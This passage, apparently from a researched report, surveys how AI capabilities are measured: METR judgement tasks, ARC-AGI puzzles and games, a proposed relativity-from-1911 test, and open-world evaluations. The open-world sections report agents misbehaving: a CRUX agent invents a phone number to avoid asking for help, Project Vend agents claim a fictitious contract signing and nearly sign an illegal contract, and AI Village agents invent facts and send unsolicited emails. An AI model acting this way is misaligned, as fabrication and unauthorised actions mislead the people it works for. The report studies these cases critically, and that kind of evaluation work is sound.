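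Cooper and colleagues score a model on how it ranks pairs of critiques of the same text. When the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error for that pair is the difference between the two human ratings, and its final error is the average over all pairs. If people rated three critiques 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the model swapped the first two, its final error would be 0.3 / 3, or 0.1. Confusing an excellent critique with a good one therefore adds less error than confusing it with a terrible one.

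The human standard depends heavily on one person, Cooper, who made 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The paper's experiments rank models by how well their ratings match hers, so a model that disagrees with her loses points even when it is right. The other raters worked with her on the dataset and discussed their largest disagreements, though the dataset keeps their original ratings. If METR took its human comparison from the same group, part of the human advantage could come from a shared philosophical outlook.

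Models could also do quite well on the dataset by recognizing a critique's style, because AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak and long ones by the dataset's creators are almost always strong. If a model still does worse than people, a lack of clues can't be the reason.

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A rise from "clearly below" to "borderline" is encouraging, but no one can calculate a doubling time from it.

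### Looking inside a company

METR has also studied AI's contribution to research without setting any task. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speedup.

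This evidence comes from real projects, with the colleagues, changing plans and unclear goals that test builders have to remove. But people at Anthropic were working alongside the AI, so it measures something different from the other tests. Suppose programming and running experiments take half a team's time, and choosing and interpreting them takes the other half. If AI makes the first half almost instantaneous, the team works about twice as fast, even though the AI has contributed no research judgement. A doubling of speed is therefore consistent with the rejection of the two papers.

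In that example, the team could not exceed twice its old speed until AI also helped with the second half. METR's view that no bottleneck is in sight is therefore better evidence about research judgement than the doubling is. But outsiders can check that view less easily than they can check a count of released models or their scores. METR also measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, so even with inside access it had to rely partly on the kind of test whose relevance is in question.

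Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on the missing material. But this material was the kind of evidence that benefits most from additional readers. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

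In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), an outsider, redrew a public graph of the capabilities of Anthropic's models. The data fit quite well with a jump when the company introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is within METR's interval. But dprkay had to guess which unnamed model on the graph belonged to the Mythos family, and a graph of scores can't show how much of the change AI caused.

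METR's record gives readers some reason to trust its judgement. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of its staff's AI use, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. METR's own report in November had the same weakness, though this time an outside organization had read the evidence.

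### Why the scores are low

| Design | What counts as success | Who decides | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery (Epoch AI) | A large share of a human method's gain | A numerical score, after people exclude inflated results | Whether a typical researcher would do better |
| Shadow evaluation (Kirgis and colleagues) | A paper fit for a top conference | The authors of the human paper | How often agents would succeed |
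| Judgement tasks (METR) | Useful test designs; ratings close to those of experts | METR's staff; the expert raters | Whether other experts would agree |
| Inside access (METR) | Faster progress at the company | METR, from mostly unpublished evidence | What AI could do without people |

Harsh grading can't explain the result of the rediscovery test, because that result is based on training scores. It is also a poor explanation for the two rejections. An AI referee, which had no approach of its own to defend, raised many of the same objections as the authors, who may have disliked an approach that wasn't theirs. No research taste is needed to see that an agent broke the page limit or stopped exploring after five hours of a planned two days.

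METR's judgement tasks are more open to this objection. METR's researchers might judge one another's test designs as harshly as the maintainers in its March study judged human code. Mixing in human designs, as METR did with the code changes, would show how much of the shortfall is due to the models rather than to strict grading.

The small number of trials is a more serious problem. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, so two rejections alone are very weak evidence of its success rate. But chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the failures had the same pattern. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures in all five of their runs, including two pilot runs and the one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO in much the same way.

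Weak judgement best explains most of the low scores among models from mid-2026. The models dropped good ideas on little evidence, and responded to criticism by rewording claims when they should have changed the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree about whether to call this poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a habit of sticking to early decisions. Many also think better software around the model, or a better model, might improve the results.

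The evidence is much too thin to say how large the weakness is or how fast it is shrinking. Even with twenty shadow evaluations, an agent's success rate would have a standard error of up to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points. Those evaluations would require twenty unpublished papers with willing authors, about $60,000 for model use, and days of expert reading for each project. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, but all three models had successors by December 2026.

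## Testing with unfamiliar puzzles and games

Realistic tests of research are slow and expensive to repeat. Some researchers instead use tasks small enough for a program to score exactly, and try to test general ability by making them unfamiliar rather than realistic. An AI system may fix the shop's tax bug because it has practised on ten thousand similar bugs, but practice is a less likely explanation if it solves a kind of problem that nobody has posed before.

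### A score over every possible environment

Raji and colleagues criticized general benchmarks for sampling from a population that nobody had defined. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything in which an agent observes, acts and receives rewards, as in a game, provided that a computer program could simulate it. An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its rewards over all such environments, with simpler ones counting for more:

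universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth. A chess program would score very low, because it does well in only one environment.

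This test leaves nothing out, but nobody can run it, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, instead sampled environments by generating random programs in a tiny programming language. They ran simple learning agents in these environments and averaged the rewards.

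The result then depends on the language, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while Agent B earns 0.5 and 0.9. In a language where the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 5, A scores 0.119 and B scores 0.091. If the maze takes 5 bits and the card game 3, the ranking reverses, with A scoring 0.053 and B scoring 0.128. Two languages can differ only by a limited amount, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. But even a 10-bit translator allows a weight to differ by a factor of about a thousand.

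The preference for simplicity is also open to question. Legg and Hutter base it on Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The weighting greatly affects how much each environment counts. If the shortest simulation of the online shop and its customers took 1,000 bits, surely far too few, the shop would count for less than one part in 10³⁰⁰.

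### Skill, priors and experience

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different definition in a 2019 paper, "On the Measure of Intelligence". Chollet's starting point is that developers can buy skill with enough practice or programming. If one programmer can fix the tax bug after seeing ten thousand similar bugs and another can fix it after an afternoon with the manual, they have the same skill, but the second learned it far more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency in acquiring skills, over a range of tasks. For a single task, a simplified version is:

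intelligence = skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning, whether from evolution or from its developers. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what that experience covers. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed five times as much prior knowledge and experience, that one scores a fifth as high.

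Chollet defines these quantities in terms of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. He tries to control them through the design of his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Its puzzles rely only on "Core Knowledge", such as the ideas that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. Each puzzle comes with a few examples and has its own rule.

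The original ARC therefore measures only skill, as the percentage of puzzles solved. It limits the experience a solver gets within a puzzle but doesn't measure what the solver learned earlier. A person has handled objects since childhood, and an AI model has trained on a large part of the internet and perhaps on millions of practice puzzles. ARC also assumes its puzzles are hard to generalize to, without measuring how hard they are for a particular system. A high score is good evidence of efficient learning only if the solver hasn't practised on similar puzzles.

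### One puzzle

This small invented puzzle follows ARC's format. Dots are black cells, G is green and Y is yellow.

```
Example 1                      Example 2                      Test
. . . . . .  →  . . . . . .    . G G G G .  →  . G G G G .    . . G G G .
. G G G . .     . G G G . .    . G . . G .     . G Y Y G .    G G G . G .
. G . G . .     . G Y G . .    . G G G G .     . G G G G .    G . . . G .
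. G G G . .     . G G G . .    . G . G . .     . G . G . .    G G G G G .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .    . . . . . .     . . . . . .    G . . . G .
```

. . . . . .
```

The solver has to produce the output for the test grid with every cell correct. The rule is to fill completely enclosed areas with yellow. In the first example, a black cell between two green ones turns yellow, which would also fit a rule that fills every black cell between two green cells in its row. The second example rules this out, because the gap in its fourth row lies between two green cells but is open at the bottom and stays black. In the test grid, four cells inside the bent outline turn yellow, and the three in the fifth row stay black.

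A program can check the answer instantly, but the solver has to work out the rule from two examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version of ARC. Chollet co-founded the organization, which now runs the benchmark.

### How AI learned to solve the puzzles

For years, AI systems did badly on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. In a 2020 competition with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to each puzzle's examples before answering.

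ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 model, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.5% in December 2024. Running it cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 per puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

This history is some evidence that ARC measured an ability other benchmarks missed. Between 2019 and 2024, language models improved on many tests as developers trained them on more data, but they made little progress on ARC. ARC scores rose sharply once models could adapt or reason while working on a puzzle.

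ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. The designers tested it on more than 400 people without special training to make sure every puzzle was solvable. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% with a small model trained on artificial puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) emphasized the growing use of "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly checks and improves its solution.

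By December 2026 this version was nearly saturated too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen earned this score on hidden puzzles.

The competition entries are also cheap to run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several AI agents write programs that turn the example inputs into the outputs, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system ran for up to twelve hours on four modest AI chips. At an assumed $1 per chip per hour, a run costs at most $48, or 20 cents for each of the competition's 240 puzzles. This excludes the cost of developing the system and its language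 model.

Much simpler systems can solve a fair share of the puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half, and it solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program with no neural network to solve 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test for $0.000035 per puzzle. Neither system is generally intelligent in any ordinary sense. Chollet's definition allows for this by counting what designers build into a system as priors, but the published percentage isn't adjusted for those priors.

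### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, then presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In an invented example, the player presses a key and sees a blue block move. After a few more moves, the player learns that gray cells stop the block. The level ends when the player moves the block onto a white square. The next level has two blocks that move together.

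The designers use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". They also try to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. To check this, they ask whether a single program at most half as long as two separate solutions could solve two games. If so, the games are probably too similar.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is:

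level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human standard is 10 actions and an AI system needs 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. A system can earn a little extra on levels where it beats the human standard, but the total for a game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

Agents that have learned very different amounts of a game can get similar scores. An agent that completes all five levels but always needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. One that matches people on the first two levels but never completes the third gets 20%.

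Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because it measures how much experience a player needs within the game. But it doesn't count thinking, so a system can reason for an hour between moves or run calculations without losing points. It still leaves out everything the system learned before the game.

The human standard is fairly high. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them could complete. For each level, the standard is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it, so players who got stuck don't count. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from game records that the average human tester would score 48%. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by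 some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

At launch, the best AI model scored 0.5%. The leading models did no better in the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 &amp; Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. Scores then rose faster than on either earlier version:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
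| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. In the standard setup, the run on 55 hidden games cost about $26,000, or $475 per game. Lowering the reasoning effort to medium raised the cost to about $48,000 because Astra then needed more actions.

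### When the puzzles become familiar

Once a puzzle format has appeared, developers can train models on imitations of it, as they can with software tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that a model can write and solve the imitations itself, with a program checking its answers. After the model has practised on millions of imitations, a hidden test puzzle may closely resemble one of them.

The Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC stores each color as a number, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor which number stood for which color. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, both of which match ARC's code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

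The Foundation's main defense is to hide most of the test. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones and use different mechanics. Another 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 more for the competition, whose entries run offline. The official leaderboard doesn't count results on the public games, because a program that replays human moves can score 100% on them. ARC Prize (2026) says the hidden set makes the games impossible to memorize.

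That works well against memorization, but developers can still train on thousands of imitation games. The Foundation tries to leave specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months could therefore reflect better general learning, practice on similar games, or both.

The competition gives clearer evidence of some ability to learn new rules. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and its system had no internet access and could not have seen the hidden games. But the team built the system for this kind of game, so the score also partly reflects the team's ingenuity. Frieder concludes that a similar entry's performance came from many separate design and training choices.

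The Foundation's other defense is to release a new version when an old one becomes too easy. This makes the test unfamiliar again, but scores can no longer be compared over time, because 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 are not on a common scale. METR's horizons are similarly hard to compare when they come from different sets of tasks.

### The same model with two scores

The large gaps between setups in the table support another objection, that the scores depend too much on how the test presents a game. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It found that much of the cause was the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and carries out its moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. In long games,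 it could no longer see its oldest moves either.

OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized the earlier conversation when it grew too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its official score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra confirm that memory matters a great deal.

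Scores may also depend on how the games are presented. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short pieces of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of these versions, although it had scored 0.4% on the official hidden games. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public games are easier and some spatial puzzles had no exact equivalent in text. *DiG-bench* also counted completed levels, while the official score penalizes extra actions.

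The Foundation argues that the format does not hold models back. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed after studying three other public games. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The first game shows that a model can play through the existing format, while the second shows that a harness that helps with one game may be useless in another. These results don't rule out that a more natural format would make a difference.

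Harnesses can also contain much of the strategy. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. This raised the score to about 99% without changing the models, though only on public games. They also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

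The Decoder reports that Chollet thought letting companies use different settings might be unfair, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, is a reasonable solution. The score with memory is probably better for comparing AI with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models, but it puts models trained to rely on retained reasoning at a disadvantage. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in that setup, which is weak evidence that Fable learns games better.

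### Easy for people, hard for AI

Even a perfect score may be weak evidence of how well a model would do at work. In an October 2026 article about Astra's results, EconoTimes points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, so it was unclear whether the model met the part of OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that concerns economically valuable work. An ARC game takes a person at most about 20 minutes, involves no customers or colleagues, and doesn't change while the player thinks.

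The games restore the need to find the goal, which most benchmarks remove. But a designer has already chosen that goal, and the game shows when the player has reached it. The manager making the shop's product decision has no preset answer to find and gets no signal when she is right.

ARC Prize describes the series as a way of measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human ability, and doesn't treat a high score on one version as proof of AGI. In Chollet's view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, AI is expected to beat each version, and the important question is whether the designers can then find another gap.

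This standard avoids having to list every ability that belongs to general intelligence, but it depends on how wide a range of tasks the designers consider. METR estimated that an AI model from 2025 could handle only about two minutes of making coffee, which suggests that tasks outside the computer that are easy for people may remain hard for AI long after the games are solved. The standard also leaves out work that is difficult for most people, such as research, so a system could have no weakness that an ordinary person would notice in an afternoon and still be a poor scientist.

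ARC Prize now plans to test something closer to research. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will require test-takers to invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. Keeping such tasks easy for ordinary people will be harder, and so will scoring ideas that the designers didn't expect.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test of invention. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report by 张 (2026). Einstein completed the theory in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis regards this as a test of AGI, which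 he expects within two to three years.

Success would be easy to recognize because physicists know the equations and could check whether the model's theory explains the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The task is also suitably hard, because the model would have to replace accepted ideas about space and time rather than combine them.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that current language models would fail. Zahavy thinks a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with them. There were too few observations to find the theory as a pattern in data, so Einstein had to leap from experience to new principles. Zahavy thinks a machine would need something like a simulation of the physical world to do the same. The prediction is based on an argument about how the models work, and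 only an experiment could settle whether it is right.

The first experiments are much smaller than the test Hassabis has in mind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led to quantum theory and relativity. It mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light particles. It often seemed to imitate the language of old physics texts without understanding them. The experiment is weak evidence of what a large company could achieve, because one person built the model and trained it on the limited writing that survives from the period.

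It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on texts dated before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Documents may have the wrong date, and digital copies of old texts can include newer material. In a test of general relativity, a single modern footnote could reveal the answer.

The cutoff has to exclude the answer but keep what Einstein started from, and it isn't obvious where to put it. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. A model with access to both would begin partway to the theory. Hla gave his model a similar advantage by including Einstein's elevator thought experiment in the prompt. If testers remove such clues, the model has further to go than Einstein did in 1911, but if they leave them in,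 they have already supplied part of the discovery.

The test would also give only one result. If the model failed, a larger model might still have succeeded, or the same model might have if asked a different question. If it produced the right equations on its thousandth attempt, testers would have picked them out because they already knew the answer, which Einstein did not. Repeating the test would mean finding another discovery of the same importance and another collection of texts with no trace of it. Developers would also know the famous candidates in advance and could adjust their methods until one worked.

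## Watching AI do real jobs over days or weeks

Testing whether a model could derive general relativity would give a single result from one long run. Researchers already test AI this way on more ordinary jobs, such as publishing an app or running a shop. These tests lack a benchmark's many repeatable tasks, but they can include the customers, delays and paperwork that benchmark builders have to remove.

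### What counts as open-world

Kapoor and colleagues call these tests open-world evaluations and describe them along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed copy of the surroundings | Live users, services or platforms |
| Duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in steps that depend on one another |
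| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the test | People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested |
| Assessment | An average score | Close study of what the agent did |

No single criterion decides whether a test belongs in this category. In 2025 Anthropic streamed Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. The stream belongs here even though the game is a closed environment, because it was one long task that people judged by watching. The Remote Labor Index fits the definition less well, because it has many projects and raters see only the results.

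Some projects use agents to do real work rather than to test them. Anthropic's agents, for example, searched the Firefox browser for security flaws so that the flaws could be fixed. Kapoor and colleagues count such projects as evaluations only if someone systematically and publicly documents what the agent did.

### Getting an app through Apple's review

Kapoor and colleagues run a series of open-world evaluations called CRUX. In the first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing process than the programming, which other tests had already covered. The agent had to sign the app with Apple's certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance forms, prepare screenshots and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers.

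The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model work on a computer for days. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub. The team told it that this was a test and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over tasks such as proving it was human.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

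People stepped in five times. They logged in to the developer account, approved a two-factor sign-in prompt that Apple doesn't let software click, restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and gave the approval that Apple requires before release. The fifth time was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it had already received. When a team member suggested looking for them, it found a stored access key and carried on.

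The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent waiting for Apple to reply, because the team had set the agent to check for a response every five minutes. Partway through, without any instruction, the agent began delegating these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

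The team discovered the agent's other error only by reading the logs, which record its actions, reasoning and screenshots. The agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app despite the invented number, a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with formatting errors.

The count of one avoidable intervention therefore leaves out the more worrying error. If a test penalizes requests for help, an agent can score higher by making something up than by asking. Kapoor and colleagues think that telling the agent about the test may have encouraged it to do this, though they can't be sure.

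The experiment is good evidence that an agent could get a simple app through Apple's process with very little help. It is weaker evidence about difficult cases, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections for the agent to answer. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result. Setting up the agent had taken about eight hours and $50, and a spammer would need to do this only once before submitting thousands of apps.

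### The later research experiment

CRUX plans a new experiment every one or two months. According to Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026), the project had completed several by May, but the article names only the app experiment. In August, Kirgis and colleagues published the CRUX experiment in which agents wrote two research papers and the researchers who wrote the original studies rejected both. The agents ran in OpenClaw with a newer Claude model than the app experiment used, so the worse result was probably not due to a weaker model.

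Before the runs, twelve collaborators wrote down their forecasts. The median was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Writing down forecasts is an easy safeguard when there are only one or two runs, because almost any result can seem obvious afterwards.

The team intervened three times, to work around a bug in OpenClaw, give the agents an extra 24 hours, and ask them to make their papers more readable. These interventions should have helped the agents, so they make the rejections more convincing. The bug may have done some harm, because the agent lost part of its working memory at each restart. It restarted 14 times in one project and five times in the other, but both papers failed in similar ways.

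### When the world keeps score

Some jobs have a built-in score, such as a shop's profit or loss. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the products, set prices, ordered stock and chatted with customers, while staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shop. The experiment was partly staged, because Andon Labs also played the wholesaler and the agent couldn't send real emails.

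The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, as a joke, other employees began ordering them too, and the agent sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave employees a discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. It announced it would stop giving discounts but began again within days.

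Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better and weekly losses became rare. But the profits don't show what had improved. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given the agent better search tools, a customer database and instructions to check costs before quoting a price. The employees who shopped there were also getting tired of pressing for discounts, which alone could have raised profits.

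A narrower score, such as the number of discounts, can be even more misleading. Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the agent also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale rather than just part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the new agent.

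Luck also matters in such a small business. The sharpest drop in the shop's value in the first phase came from buying a large batch of metal cubes. In the second phase, the chief executive praised a day with $408.75 in sales. At that scale, an $85 profit on one soft-drink sale could decide whether the shop made or lost money that week. Results also depend on how hard customers try to exploit the agent. Wall Street Journal reporters who tested it persuaded it to give away its products.

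Profit also doesn't measure how an agent earned the money. The two agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If nobody had noticed and onion prices had fallen, the illegal contract would have raised the shop's profit. The accounts also would not have shown that, during the first phase, the agent claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer.

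Andon Labs had earlier built Vending-Bench, in which AI models run a simulated vending-machine business. In a simulation, every model can start from the same conditions and run many times, which makes it much easier to separate skill from luck. But the designers have to decide in advance what can happen, and they would probably not have thought of tungsten cubes or onion contracts. Anthropic opened the real shop partly because it thought simulations were of limited use for predicting how agents would behave outside them.

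### When people have to interpret the result

In other projects, no single number is enough to measure how well the agents did. AI Village, which the group AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives several agents their own computers and a shared chat. Their goals have included raising money for charity and organizing events. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents often invented facts and got stuck in unproductive loops, though models from late 2025 did noticeably better. Scoring the agents only by how much they raised for charity would also leave out the hundreds of unsolicited emails they tried to send.

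People can disagree about a result even when there are test scores. Claude agents built a C compiler in two weeks. It passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, a widely used compiler, and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days. Critics pointed out that it was less efficient than GCC with optimizations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines of code, fixing one bug often broke something else. One user reported that it failed to compile "hello world", the first program many beginners write.

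Kapoor and colleagues think much of this disagreement arose because the project had no clear statement of what it was measuring. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can make progress on a well-defined goal for two weeks, but weak evidence that they can produce a compiler programmers would want to use.

### What one run can prove

A single success proves that an agent can do a task with a particular setup, but not that it would usually succeed. If its true success rate were 5%, it would still succeed on a single attempt one time in twenty. One success in one attempt therefore rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. If all of *n* independent attempts succeed, the lower limit is 0.05^(1/*n*):

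| Attempts, all successful | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |

So showing that an agent could publish the app at least 80% of the time would take fourteen successes in a row and cost about $14,000. The result would still apply only to this kind of app.

Whether a low success rate matters depends on the user. An online shop that needs one app shouldn't rely on an agent that may succeed only 5% of the time, but a spammer can keep trying. At $25 per submission and a 5% success rate, each published app would cost about $500, not counting the cost of accounts and of waiting for Apple. Kapoor and colleagues therefore value these tests mainly as early warnings of abilities that may soon be widespread.

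The stated goal is to find the upper bound of what agents can do. But the best result so far is a lower bound, because the same agent might do better with more money or better software. A single failure is even weaker evidence of a limit, since it rules out only success rates above 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of Pokémon Red, a game that most children finish in about 25 hours. This showed a weakness, but it didn't show that the model could never have got through.

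The 5% limit also assumes that the evaluators would have reported the run whatever its result. In May 2026, Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, object that Google didn't report how many attempts this took. A company that makes twenty attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has an 18% chance of at least one success to announce.

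Comparing agents is harder still. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long AI research tasks and found that performance varied substantially between runs. If two agents each succeed at a task half the time and each tries it once, there is a 50% chance that only one will succeed, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that it was the better agent.

Repeating a test later doesn't solve this problem, because the world changes between runs. Apple may change its rules, and the internet, which already includes the logs of the first CRUX run, will contain more code and instructions for agents to copy. If a new model publishes an app next year without help, the improvement may come partly from better models and partly from an easier test.

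### Who did the work?

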